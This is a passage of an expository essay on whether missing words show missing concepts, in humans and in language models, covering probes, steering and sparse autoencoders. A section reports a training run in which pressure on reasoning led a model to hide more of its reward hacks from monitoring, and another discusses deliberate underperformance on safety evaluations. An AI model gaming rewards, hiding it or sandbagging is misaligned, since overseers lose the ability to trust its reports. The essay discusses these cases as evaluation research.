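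Other studies also connect false-belief understanding with language, though not with any one word. Morgan and Kegl tested 22 deaf Nicaraguans aged 7 to 39 and found that access to sign language by age ten strongly predicted success on false-belief tests. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) reviews studies of deaf children with delayed language, who were late to pass even tests designed to need almost no words. Their vocabulary and their grasp of sentences such as "he thinks that the toy is under the bed" both predicted how they did. That construction lets a speaker report a belief without endorsing it, so grammar may be as important as a verb for "think".

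*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, by Gagne and Coppola, reports tests of adult homesigners, who have no conventional language. The homesigners failed false-belief tests but did as well as the comparison groups on a similar test about photographs, in which someone photographs a scene and then changes it, and the participant says what the photograph shows. So they could distinguish an outdated picture of a scene from the scene itself, and their trouble was specifically with beliefs. But some of the Spanish speakers with little schooling also failed the false-belief tests, though Spanish has verbs for thinking and knowing. Failure on these tests therefore can't always be due to missing words, and familiarity with this kind of puzzle probably matters.

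There is also some evidence that babies too young to talk about a person's mistake still expect that person to look in the wrong place, although other laboratories have had trouble repeating the results. If the finding is right, people are somewhat sensitive to beliefs without language, and the Nicaraguan results concern the ability to reason deliberately about a belief and act on the answer.

### Losing words after learning them

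Brain damage can cause aphasia, a loss of language, in adults who have used language for decades. Some can still do things that the Pirahã and the homesigners could not. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severe aphasia who could no longer use grammar to tell who did what to whom in a sentence. All three could still solve arithmetic problems, including ones where brackets set the order of operations. Varley and Michael Siegal had earlier found that a man with severe aphasia could pass tests of false belief. In 2024 Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson cited cases like these to argue that language is mainly a tool for communication and that much complex thought does not depend on it.

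Piantadosi and Gibson also co-wrote the Tsimane' study, which concluded that number words make concepts of large exact numbers possible. The two positions are compatible because someone can need words to acquire a concept and no longer need them to use it, just as a person who learned a route from a map may later be able to walk it without the map. Before they fell ill, Varley's patients had spent years counting and talking about what other people thought. Their cases are evidence that a concept can survive the loss of the language that helped to build it, but they can't show whether someone could have acquired the concept without that language.

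The men in the 2005 study also had some difficulty with number words, but they could still read and write digits, and a written 9 can represent an exact number much as the word "nine" does. Pirahã adults have neither digits nor words for exact numbers. The men had also lost more grammar than vocabulary, so their arithmetic is better evidence about whether calculation needs sentences than about whether it needs names for numbers.

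Other patients do lose arithmetic along with language, but one loss may not cause the other. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders*, a 2026 review, describes a study that compared 14 people who had a progressive form of aphasia with 28 healthy people. The patients could still recognise digits and compare quantities fairly well, but they had serious trouble calculating. Their overall scores on number tasks remained lower after the researchers adjusted for their language loss, so the disease probably also damages something besides language that calculation needs.

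Anyone inferring concepts from missing words needs to know the speaker's history. A person who has lost a word has usually had years to connect the concept with other knowledge and symbols, so the missing word is very weak evidence that the concept is gone too. A missing word is better evidence that someone lacks the concept if they never had the word, and better still if they have never had any other way to express the idea.

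### Which concepts are likely to need words

The number and belief studies suggest some features that make a concept depend on words. One is that people can't see the relevant difference, whereas they can see how a bottle differs from a jar. Large exact numbers and beliefs both have this feature. A boy who wrongly thinks his toy is under the bed may look exactly like a boy who is right. People learn much of what they know about one another's beliefs by being told.

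The concept also has to last beyond the moment. The Pirahã could match the number of spools exactly while the spools were in front of them, but failed when they had to remember the number. A stable symbol is most useful for an idea that people must keep exact while they do something with it, and much less useful when they can get the idea from their surroundings. A cook holding a jar doesn't need a word for its capacity to know what would fit in it.

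A concept may also depend on its place in a system. Eleven is the number after ten and before twelve, and children learn it by being taught the sequence. The Mundurukú word for five is not part of such a sequence, and it does not mean exactly five. Many technical concepts probably depend on a system too, although none of these studies tested them. Someone without words or other symbols for numbers, for example, is unlikely to have a full concept of a prime number.

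Even for concepts like these, speakers' lack of a single word is weak evidence that they lack the concept if they can express it by combining other words. Awetý speakers express 19 with a five-word phrase about pairs of toes and crossing over to the other foot. By the strict standard for lexical gaps, the language therefore has no word for 19, but its speakers can still lay out 19 blocks.

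## Testing language models by what they say

Awetý speakers can show they understand 19 by laying out 19 blocks. A language model produces only text, even if a program turns that text into actions, so testers must decide what text counts as evidence of a concept. The table lists five common tests, from the weakest evidence to the strongest. Each is illustrated with the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing something because of what you have already spent on it.

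| What the model does | Example | How it could pass without the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the word unprompted | Writes "sunk cost" in advice about a failing restaurant | The phrase is common in business advice |
| Defines the word | Explains what a sunk cost is | Textbooks define it in nearly the same words |
| Recognises a new instance | Spots the fallacy in a story about someone sitting through a bad film | The story mentions the price of the ticket |
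| Applies the idea from a description that omits its name | Reads that money already gone should not affect a choice, then advises someone with a half-built shed | It recognises a textbook example in disguise |
| Uses the idea to finish a task | Manages a budget and drops a project that is no longer worth finishing | Some other rule leads to the same decision |

This order ranks passes by how informative they are, and failures need a different order. A model that has the concept of sunk cost can still mismanage a budget because it misread a file or added wrongly, and it can leave out the term "sunk cost" because it used plainer words. The most informative failure is on an easy question about a clear case, provided the model can answer questions in the same format about other concepts.

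A definition also has to be correct, and fluent writing can hide an error. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only on Classical Chinese, the literary language that Chinese writers used until the early twentieth century. When they asked it what Bitcoin was, it wrote a scholarly passage about the ritual jades that feudal lords presented at the Zhou court, probably because the Chinese name for Bitcoin ends in a character that once meant a ceremonial gift.

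### How the choice of test changes the verdict

A test of whether a model recognises new instances of a concept needs instances the model has not seen. Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their poems from competitions held after each model's training data ended, and paid economics doctoral students to write examples in game theory. For psychological biases, they used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

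Their results show that how well a model appears to understand a concept depends heavily on the test, even when it has defined the concept correctly. DeepSeek-R1 was the best of the seven models at judging whether an example fitted a concept, with about 24% wrong, but it tied for worst at editing an example so that it did or didn't fit, failing 52% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as good at judging, with 25% wrong, but failed only 29% of the editing tasks.

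A technical term may be enough to call up a memorised answer, so a test can describe a concept without naming it. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical vocabulary and ask models to solve them. Such a puzzle might describe animals that vary, resemble their parents and have more young than can survive, and the model would be asked what will happen over many generations. A model that answers well doesn't need the phrase "natural selection". Still, removing the terms makes recall harder but doesn't rule it out, since anyone who has read a biology textbook would recognise the puzzle at once, and so would a model trained on thousands of them.

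Invented ideas avoid that problem. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of made-up languages to several models without example sentences. The rules often required text that would be very unlikely in ordinary writing, so a model that merely continued familiar patterns would break them. The researchers collected 50 outputs from each model for each rule. For each rule, at least one model clearly complied, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. The models also wrote differently when the prompt told them to use a rule than when it merely contained the rule, so seeing the relevant words was not enough to produce the effect.

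These results are good evidence that a model can learn an idea from a description and apply it, but not that it had the idea beforehand, because the prompt supplied it. Testing what a model learned in training requires a puzzle like AInstein's, with some risk that the model will recognise it.

### Asking for a judgment or measuring probabilities

A model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Researchers with access to the model's probabilities can compare the two without asking it anything. They can also quote the phrase and ask the model which word is more likely to come next, but then the model has to interpret the question and report its prediction, in addition to having learned the grammar.

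*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared prompting with measuring probabilities directly on six models, the largest from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose between "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", and tell good English sentences from bad ones. Measuring probabilities nearly always gave higher scores than prompting. The two methods also agreed less as the question became less like ordinary word prediction.

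At the time, other researchers were drawing strong conclusions from prompts alone. One group had asked GPT-3 to judge unusual sentences and reported a "critical lack of understanding even of high-frequency words". Hu and Levy replied that a model that fails such a prompt may still have learned the pattern. They suggested treating a model's probabilities as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance.

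The linguist Roni Katzir argued that the distinction between competence and performance does not apply to language models. A person who gets lost in a complicated sentence can recover with more time, but a model calculates its probabilities in full every time, so he concluded that its errors must be errors of competence. This argument is weaker now that some models reason in writing before they answer, because those models do benefit from more time. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped models recall facts they had stored.

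In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) borrowed from child psychology the idea of a task demand, a difficulty in a test that is unrelated to the ability being tested. Babies of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the name, so a test that required speech would underestimate how many words they understand. Hu and Frank expected task demands to hinder weak models more than strong ones.

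They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. One of the tasks was to complete a grid of digits:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 5 9 3 | 8 9 2 | 1 9 7 |
| 8 4 7 | 1 4 3 | 5 4 2 |
| 1 2 2 | 5 2 7 | ? |

The middle digit stays the same along each row, while the first and last digits take the same three values in every row, in a different order. So the answer is 8 2 3. A model has to use both patterns to get it, but doesn't need a name for either. Hu and Frank scored the models on whether they wrote the answer and whether they gave it a higher probability than the listed alternatives.

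Models generally did better when choosing an answer than when writing one, and better when tested on probabilities than on prompted judgments. In three of the four tasks, the advantage of the easier format was reliably smaller for larger models. It also shrank during one model's training, so the easier format revealed an ability earlier. In the Pythia family, however, the gap was roughly the same at every size. Where the gap does shrink with size, the model size at which an ability is first reported may depend partly on the test.

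An easier format can also make a model look more capable than it is. In Hu and Frank's fourth task, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The intuitive answer for the price of the coat is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. When the researchers compared only those two answers, the larger models gave the wrong one a much higher probability, while the small models gave the right one a slightly higher probability. The small models scored well on this comparison without being able to do the sum, since they gave other, stranger answers a much higher probability than either.

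### What larger models changed

Later studies make it harder to treat probabilities as the true measure. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested a distinction that English speakers use constantly, though few know that linguists call it "focus". Suppose Mary gave her teacher a book and nothing else, and also gave a friend a book. Then, with capitals marking stress, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false.

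Pasternak wrote 282 pairs of sentences like these, marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals and bold type, and tested 17 models on them. Every model did better than chance when he compared the probabilities of the two sentences in each pair. For the smaller models, comparing probabilities worked better than prompting, as in the earlier studies. For the three larger models in Google's Gemma 4 family, however, prompting them to choose the better sentence worked far better than comparing probabilities. For two of them, the difference was that large with only one of two wordings of the question.

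His explanation is that models seldom stress a word spontaneously, so the low probability of any stress obscures their preference for stress in the right place. A prompt that contains both sentences avoids this, because the model doesn't have to write the stress itself. To check, he replaced the capitals and bold type with random strings of punctuation, which models would be even less likely to write. Scores fell with both prompts and probabilities, but proportionally more with probabilities, which supports his explanation. Inferring a missing concept from a rare word has the same problem, because a model may seldom use a word for reasons of style even if it has the concept.

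*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song et al., 2025) raises a further doubt about what prompted answers measure. If a model's answers reported its own probabilities, they should predict those probabilities better than a nearly identical model's answers do. Song and colleagues found no evidence of this across 21 open models, although prompts and probabilities both gave accurate results. If the same is true of concepts, a model's statement that it does or doesn't understand something deserves about as much weight as a similar model's statement about the first model, and testers would learn more by giving the model a problem to solve.

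Pasternak compares probabilities to producing language and prompts to understanding it, and thinks neither has to be the true measure of what a model has learned. That seems right. Researchers would have underrated the small models if they had relied only on prompts, and the large Gemma models if they had relied only on probabilities.

### Knowledge without an expression of doubt

The Classical Chinese model offers a clearer case of a model whose probabilities contain a distinction that its text does not express. Chen and colleagues measured perplexity, a standard score for how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens it is

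exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 30 means the model predicted the text about as well as if it had been choosing among 30 equally likely tokens at each step.

The test used 92 prompts about real events, such as the general Huo Qubing marching out from Longxi, and 92 about invented ones, such as an order to the general Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire. Average perplexity was 31.3 for the real events and 74.7 for the invented ones, 2.39 times as high. Another 92 prompts added an invented action to a real event. For example, one described the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination in 1057, which is true, and added that he presented the art of flying. These prompts had the highest average perplexity, 132.8.

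Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model encoded historical facts. The complete prompts about real events appeared at most once in the training text, so the model had not simply memorised them. But the phrase about Huo Qubing leaving Longxi appears there 40 times, while the phrase about conquering the Arabs never appears. Much of the difference may come from the model's familiarity with certain phrases, which is a modest kind of historical knowledge.

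None of this appeared as doubt in what the model wrote. For example, when a prompt said that the explorer Zhang Qian had come back from India with the art of flight, the model continued that the emperor was greatly pleased and rewarded him. As training went on, the gap in perplexity between real and invented events grew, but the model did not express uncertainty more often.

The team found much the same in seven older models trained on English or Japanese. None hedged significantly more on questions it could not answer. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, gave the population of Mars as 6.6 billion. (The two smallest Japanese models did not separate real from invented history in their probabilities either, so they had no hidden distinction to express.)

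Chen and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't learn to say "I don't know" from predicting text alone, and needs training aimed at that. Their evidence is too narrow to support this general claim. The largest model they tested had about 1.6 billion parameters, and they asked each English model only 30 questions and each Japanese model only ten. The models also had no training in answering people and only continue documents. A chronicle that reports a flying machine rarely goes on to say that the chronicler made it up, so a model can continue the chronicle well without expressing any doubt, whatever the model has encoded about the event.

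### Words that follow the genre

The Classical Chinese model sometimes wrote phrases such as "I do not know". They appeared in 8.3% of its answers on familiar subjects and 3.5% of its answers on unfamiliar ones, whereas expressions of doubt would be more common on unfamiliar subjects. The difference comes from the training texts, in which a minister addressing the emperor would often begin "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed and confident answer. The model reproduced this formula in similar exchanges, but had no such pattern to follow for questions about things outside those texts.

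The comparison comes from seven stages of a single training run, which are not independent, so Chen and colleagues call it suggestive. The averages for the other languages are consistent with it. The English models, trained on web pages, used words of doubt in about 4% of answers, whether or not the question was answerable. The Japanese models, trained partly on Wikipedia, almost never used them. Someone who took these words literally would have thought the Chinese model was the most modest.

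People use such formulas too. Someone who writes "I'm no expert, but" is usually about to give an opinion. This rarely misleads readers, because they know the convention and can read what follows.

When newer models write "wait" or "aha" in their reasoning before an answer, the word alone doesn't show that they have noticed a mistake. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an example in which a version of its R1-Zero model broke off from an algebra problem to write "Wait, wait" and announce an "aha moment". The model may have detected a mistake, or it may have written a phrase that tends to come at that point in such reasoning. To tell which, a tester has to examine the surrounding text. If "wait" marks self-correction, it should be more common after a wrong step than after a right one, and the model should then change course. The tester can also delete the word and let the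 model continue. If the model corrects just as many mistakes as before, the word wasn't needed for the correction, though it might still have been a sign of one.

### Training that changed the words

Training can change a model's words without improving what it does. A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run did not lead to a production model. The analysis looked for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

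During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the model's words had become. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% increase was real, bringing the total to 126. The shortcuts it didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would have thought the problem had shrunk by about 10%.

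In a similar run, Google hid the reasoning, and the hacking words stayed roughly constant. Pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused their decline in the earlier run. If so, the missing words are almost no evidence about the model's concepts, as with the Taboo models, and its solutions are better evidence.

### What a failed evaluation shows

Developers and outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities before release, and often want to conclude that a model cannot do something. That conclusion depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, examples, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's abilities.

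Let *s*(*e*) be a model's success rate with elicitation method *e*. An evaluation measures *s* for one method or a few. For safety, what matters is the highest success rate that anyone could reach with the time and money they are likely to spend:

ability = max over *e* of *s*(*e*)

Unless lucky guesses or leaked answers inflated it, a measured success rate is a lower bound on the highest rate the model can reach. A low score doesn't set an upper bound. To argue for one, testers need a reason to think other methods would not do much better, such as many serious attempts that all levelled off at about the same score.

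Developers have begun to acknowledge this in print. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argues that deception capabilities on complex tasks are weak, based partly on tests of whether a model can carry out sabotage. A caveat headed "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities" directly follows the tests. It belongs there because poor elicitation undermines arguments that rest on weak ability. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a general section on elicitation and separate ones for cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Separate sections make sense, since tools that help a model break into a computer may not help it persuade people. A model might also fail on purpose, which the report covers under "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance".

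Sometimes nobody has tried to measure the ability. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any model available in October 2026. People outside Google did not know this when the model came out, because the benchmark that measures such control did not yet exist.

Stronger elicitation can teach a model a concept it did not already have. A prompt that explains a rule may do this, as in the tests with invented languages, and a few thousand training examples certainly can. When a model trained only on historical text learns to write code from examples, it is similarly unclear whether the examples taught the skill or drew on something the model had already learned. The difference matters a great deal for a claim about what the model had already learned, but it hardly matters for a safety evaluation, since anyone misusing the model could teach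 it the same way. One check is to give the same help to a comparable model that certainly lacks the concept. If that model improves as much, the help probably taught the concept to both.

A test also needs to be tried on something that certainly has the ability. The study of homesigners did this with hearing Nicaraguans who could count. Similarly, an evaluator can train a copy of the model to have the ability and then run the usual tests on it. If the copy fails them too, the original model's failure is very weak evidence that it lacks the ability. An evaluator who suspects that the words themselves are the obstacle can also look for the concept in the model's activations.

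## Finding concepts in a model's activations

The simplest way to look for a concept in a model's activations is to train a linear probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers envy. She collects a few thousand short texts, about half of which describe an envious person, and labels each one. She then runs every text through the model and saves the activation at one layer, usually at the last token, because that activation can draw on all the text before it. Next she fits a weight for each number in the activation. The probe multiplies the numbers by their weights, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

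P(envy | *h*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A computer chooses *w* and *b* to make this quantity as small as possible over the labelled texts:

Σ log(1 + exp(−*y*(*w* · *h* + *b*))) + λ‖*w*‖²

The label *y* is 1 for envy and −1 for its absence, so the first term grows when the probe gives the wrong label with high confidence. The second term discourages large weights, which often come from fitting chance patterns in the data. The researcher leaves the model unchanged throughout, and finally tests the probe on texts she held back from training.

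A linear probe is deliberately simple. It only computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, so it can't do the inference needed to recognize that a remark about a colleague's promotion is envious. If the probe succeeds, the model has probably done most of that inference already. But the probe might instead be detecting something much simpler than envy, such as a few telltale words.

### Ambition without "ambition"

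In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They took sentences from old books and had GPT-4o write two texts modeled on each, one that implied the concept and one that did not. In one pair for ambition, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. The researchers then removed every pair that contained the concept's own word stem or that of a close synonym, such as "ambitious" or "aspire" for ambition and "envious" or "jealous" for envy.

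These are the results for Llama-3-8B, reading the last token. Guessing would score 50%.

| Concept | Texts | Layer 1 | Layer 15 | Layer 32 | Layer 32, with only 40 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 11,854 | 81% | 91% | 92% | 84% |
| Investigation | 8,296 | 83% | 90% | 92% | 83% |
| Democracy | 10,270 | 79% | 96% | 95% | 89% |
| Envy | 15,350 | 84% | 95% | 94% | 81% |

The last column is a check on whether the probe, rather than the model, has learned the concept. A full probe of this model has 4,096 weights, enough to fit many chance patterns in the data. The researchers therefore compressed each activation into a much shorter list of numbers, without using the labels, and trained smaller probes on those lists. Across the four concepts and three layers, accuracy ranged from 72% to 89% with 40 weights and from 76% to 92% with 80.

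They also scrambled either the input text or the labels during training, and accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer. This control is weaker evidence than the small probes, because a probe trained on scrambled labels has nothing to learn and would score about 50% on correctly labelled test sentences whatever the activations contained.

When they averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in a text, before the first layer had combined any of them, a probe for ambition still reached 87%. Most of the task is therefore possible from vocabulary alone. Removing a concept's name from a text leaves the words that usually accompany it, and the probe presumably relied on words such as "aim", "excel" and "milestones".

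Abdelwahab and colleagues then tried stories of 32 sentences, only two of which implied the concept. The probe's output at the last token rose during those two sentences and fell afterwards. A running average of all the activations so far did not show this pattern, and the researchers take this as evidence that the model does more than pool the words it has read. But averaging in thirty irrelevant sentences would hide almost any signal, so an average over the current sentence alone would have been a fairer comparison.

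*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with stronger alternative classifiers. The researchers probed four models for what a user's request would require: outside information, some working out, or a change to something in the world, such as a booking. The probes got all three right for 92.5 to 94.8% of 920 test requests. The researchers also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 USB-C cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that someone must check a live inventory, but the answer is in the request. On these 220 requests, the probes beat the best classifier that used only the words or a separate model's summary of the sentence by about 20 to 24 percentage points, a gap that a list of telltale words could not easily explain.

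A failed probe is much harder to interpret than a successful one. *GRADE* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant information to a question can greatly change a model's activations, which could throw off a probe trained on cleaner text. Results also depend on where the probe is applied. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that models' activations carried more information about a research idea's novelty during reasoning than during the writing of the answer, so probing only the answer would have underestimated what the model had encoded.

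### Two numbers that cannot be subtracted

Choo and colleagues also showed the same four models four examples and asked them to classify the requests in words. The models did substantially worse than the probes. However, the researchers had invented the categories, and the probes had learned them from 1,600 labelled requests. A person who had seen only four examples would make mistakes too, so part of the gap is probably due to the probes having more examples to learn from.

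In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the model Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's written replies flagged 65 of the hazards (45.1%). A probe of its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 98.2%. The researchers subtract the first percentage from the second and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behavior.

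The two figures measure different things. The 98.2% is an AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing would score 50%. The 45.1% is sensitivity, the share of hazards that the model flagged, which depends on how readily it flags messages. A model that called every message an emergency would have a sensitivity of 100% but an AUROC of 50%, so comparing a model's sensitivity with a probe's AUROC doesn't show whether its words or its activations contain more knowledge.

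The study's tables allow a fairer comparison. At the same layer, the probe classified about 96% of all 400 cases correctly, about 26 percentage points more than the model's replies. The replies were right in 281 cases, or 70%, only a little better than the 64% the model would have got by calling every case harmless.

Even that is probably too large, because a program scored the replies by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor". The model often used other wording, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", and the program counted this as a missed hazard. With a better list of phrases, the model's measured sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%. About half of the apparent misses were therefore scoring errors, in which the program recorded that the model had not noticed the danger because the reply lacked the expected words.

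The probe's score may also overstate how well it detected hazards. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients. A probe that had learned only to distinguish physicians' prose from patients' messages would have been right 80% of the time. The probe was also already about 96% accurate at the earliest layer tested, so it may have needed little of the model's later computation. The model may well have encoded more about the hazards than it wrote, but this study can't show how much more.

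### Measuring both sides the same way

Gekhman and colleagues avoided the problem by using one measure for both. For each factual question, they paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculated

*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

The score can come from a probe of the model's activations or from its output probabilities, so the two values of *K* are comparable. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Ranking the candidates by these probabilities put the right answer first in 3 of 8 pairs. Ranking them by how likely Gemma was to call each answer true when shown it did so in 5, and ranking them by the probe's score did so in all 8.

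Across three models and four kinds of question, the probe's *K* was on average 40% higher than the best score from output probabilities. Most of the extra knowledge the probe detected was hard to use. Choosing the answer it ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, partly because the correct answer was often not among the thousand the model had produced.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much of what is called hidden knowledge is barely hidden. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by one edit. The model answered YES every time, scoring 50%, while a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

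The researchers then compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

*m* = log P(YES) − log P(NO)

When a model chooses between the two words, it answers YES whenever *m* is above zero. Here *m* was always above zero, but it was usually higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89. Raising the threshold from zero to about 2.9 increased accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the activations. Giving the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over *m* shrank to less than 0.01.

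The obstacle here is a strong preference for one word. As with the Taboo models, changing the prompt reveals more than collecting another thousand answers would.

This explanation does not account for Gekhman and colleagues' result. Their measure compares answers to the same question, so adding the same amount to every score would leave *K* unchanged. But Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible properties of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. This matters less for Gekhman and colleagues' result, because their answers were mostly short names, but any claim that a model has encoded more than it expresses needs a comparison between probes and visible properties of the text.

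### Encoded information and used information

Even a perfect probe doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe finds. The letters of a sentence contain everything needed to tell whether the sentence is about envy, but nobody thinks the letters have the concept. A successful linear probe also shows that the information has become easy to read off. That is evidence that the model can tell cases apart, which is the first mark of a concept, but not that the distinction guides what the model does.

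The usual reply is to change the activation and see whether the behaviour changes. A researcher picks a direction *v*, often the average activation for one kind of case minus the average for another, and adds some amount of it while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a well-known success in which Marks and Tegmark found directions that separate true from false statements, and flipped models' outputs by changing activations along them. Changing the activations showed that these directions affect behaviour, which a probe alone could not have shown.

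Basu and colleagues had much less success with hazards. Their direction ran from the hazards the model had missed to those it had flagged.

| Change to Qwen's activations | Missed hazards it then flagged (of 79) | Flagged hazards it then missed (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen direction, strength 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chosen direction, strength 10 | 19 | 4 |

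At low strength, the chosen direction did no better than a random one. It helped at high strength, but the researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10. They conclude that the knowledge is in the model but that current methods can't reliably make the model act on it.

The intervention may instead have failed because it pushed the activations in the wrong direction. In about half of the "missed" hazards, the model had phrased its advice differently, so the direction may partly represent a choice of phrase. It was also only moderately similar to the direction that separates hazardous from harmless cases (cosine similarity 0.50, where 1 means identical directions). A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

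Adding a large amount of *v* can push activations to values they never reach in ordinary use, so even a successful result shows what the model can be made to do rather than what it normally does. Removing a representation is a better test of normal use, but the researcher has to find it first. If the model stops inferring that John is sad when she removes whatever represents sadness, it was probably relying on that representation.

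### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a concept that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of features without labels, so it may even turn up some that people have no name for. The method assumes that a model represents many more features than an activation has numbers, by giving each a slightly different direction, and that only a few are active at once. It tries to rebuild each activation *x* as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary:

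*x̂* = *b* + Σ *fᵢ*(*x*) *dᵢ*

Each *dᵢ* is the direction of one feature, and *fᵢ*(*x*) is how active that feature is, which is never below zero. Training makes the following as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*(*x*)‖*dᵢ*‖

The training loss penalises poor reconstruction of the activations and the use of many features at once. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

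In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The team found features for Rwanda, Rosalind Franklin and errors in code, and for more abstract concepts such as inner conflict.

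The researchers also tested the effect of removing features. They gave the model a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone right now, followed by "John feels". They then switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much less the model favoured "sad" over "happy". The two features with the largest effect represented sadness and a wish to be alone. The sadness feature was active even though "sad" was not in the prompt and the model had not yet written it. Some features for literal words, such as one for "alone", were highly active but had less effect on the answer. The test used one hand-picked sentence, but it shows that the model was using the representation, which a probe can't show.

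Basu and colleagues tried something similar with Qwen. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards and raised the activity of the top 20, but no output changed. They suggest that later layers compensated. However, this was not a fair test of the method, because their dictionary was built from only about 63,000 activations and an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at once, which is too many to count as sparse.

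### A missing feature is like a missing word

A model can have concepts that are missing from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Templeton and colleagues tested this with the boroughs of London. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of the boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

The earlier arithmetic also applies to missing features. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that a model has some concept about as obscure as a London borough. If the dictionary has no feature for 40% of the concepts the model has, and none for any concept the model lacks, then a missing feature lowers the probability from 50% to about 29%. This is some evidence that the model lacks the concept, but asking the model to list the boroughs would have been a far better test.

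For rarer concepts, a missing feature is even weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept, because a dictionary of limited size tends to leave them out. Templeton and colleagues looked at 100 to 200 items in each of four categories, such as chemical elements and animals, and found that whether an item had a feature depended closely on how often its name appeared in text. About 12 million features in the largest dictionary were ever active, and an item needed to appear roughly once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance of having a feature. They estimated that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion active features.

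A model can also represent a concept as a combination of features. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together pick out New York City. Speakers similarly combine words into phrases to express a concept.

Later work gives more reasons for caution. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, but they don't know how many features the model has. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose titled *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. If so, a feature may be missing from one dictionary and present in another even though the model is the same, which makes it hard to treat either dictionary as an inventory of the model's concepts.

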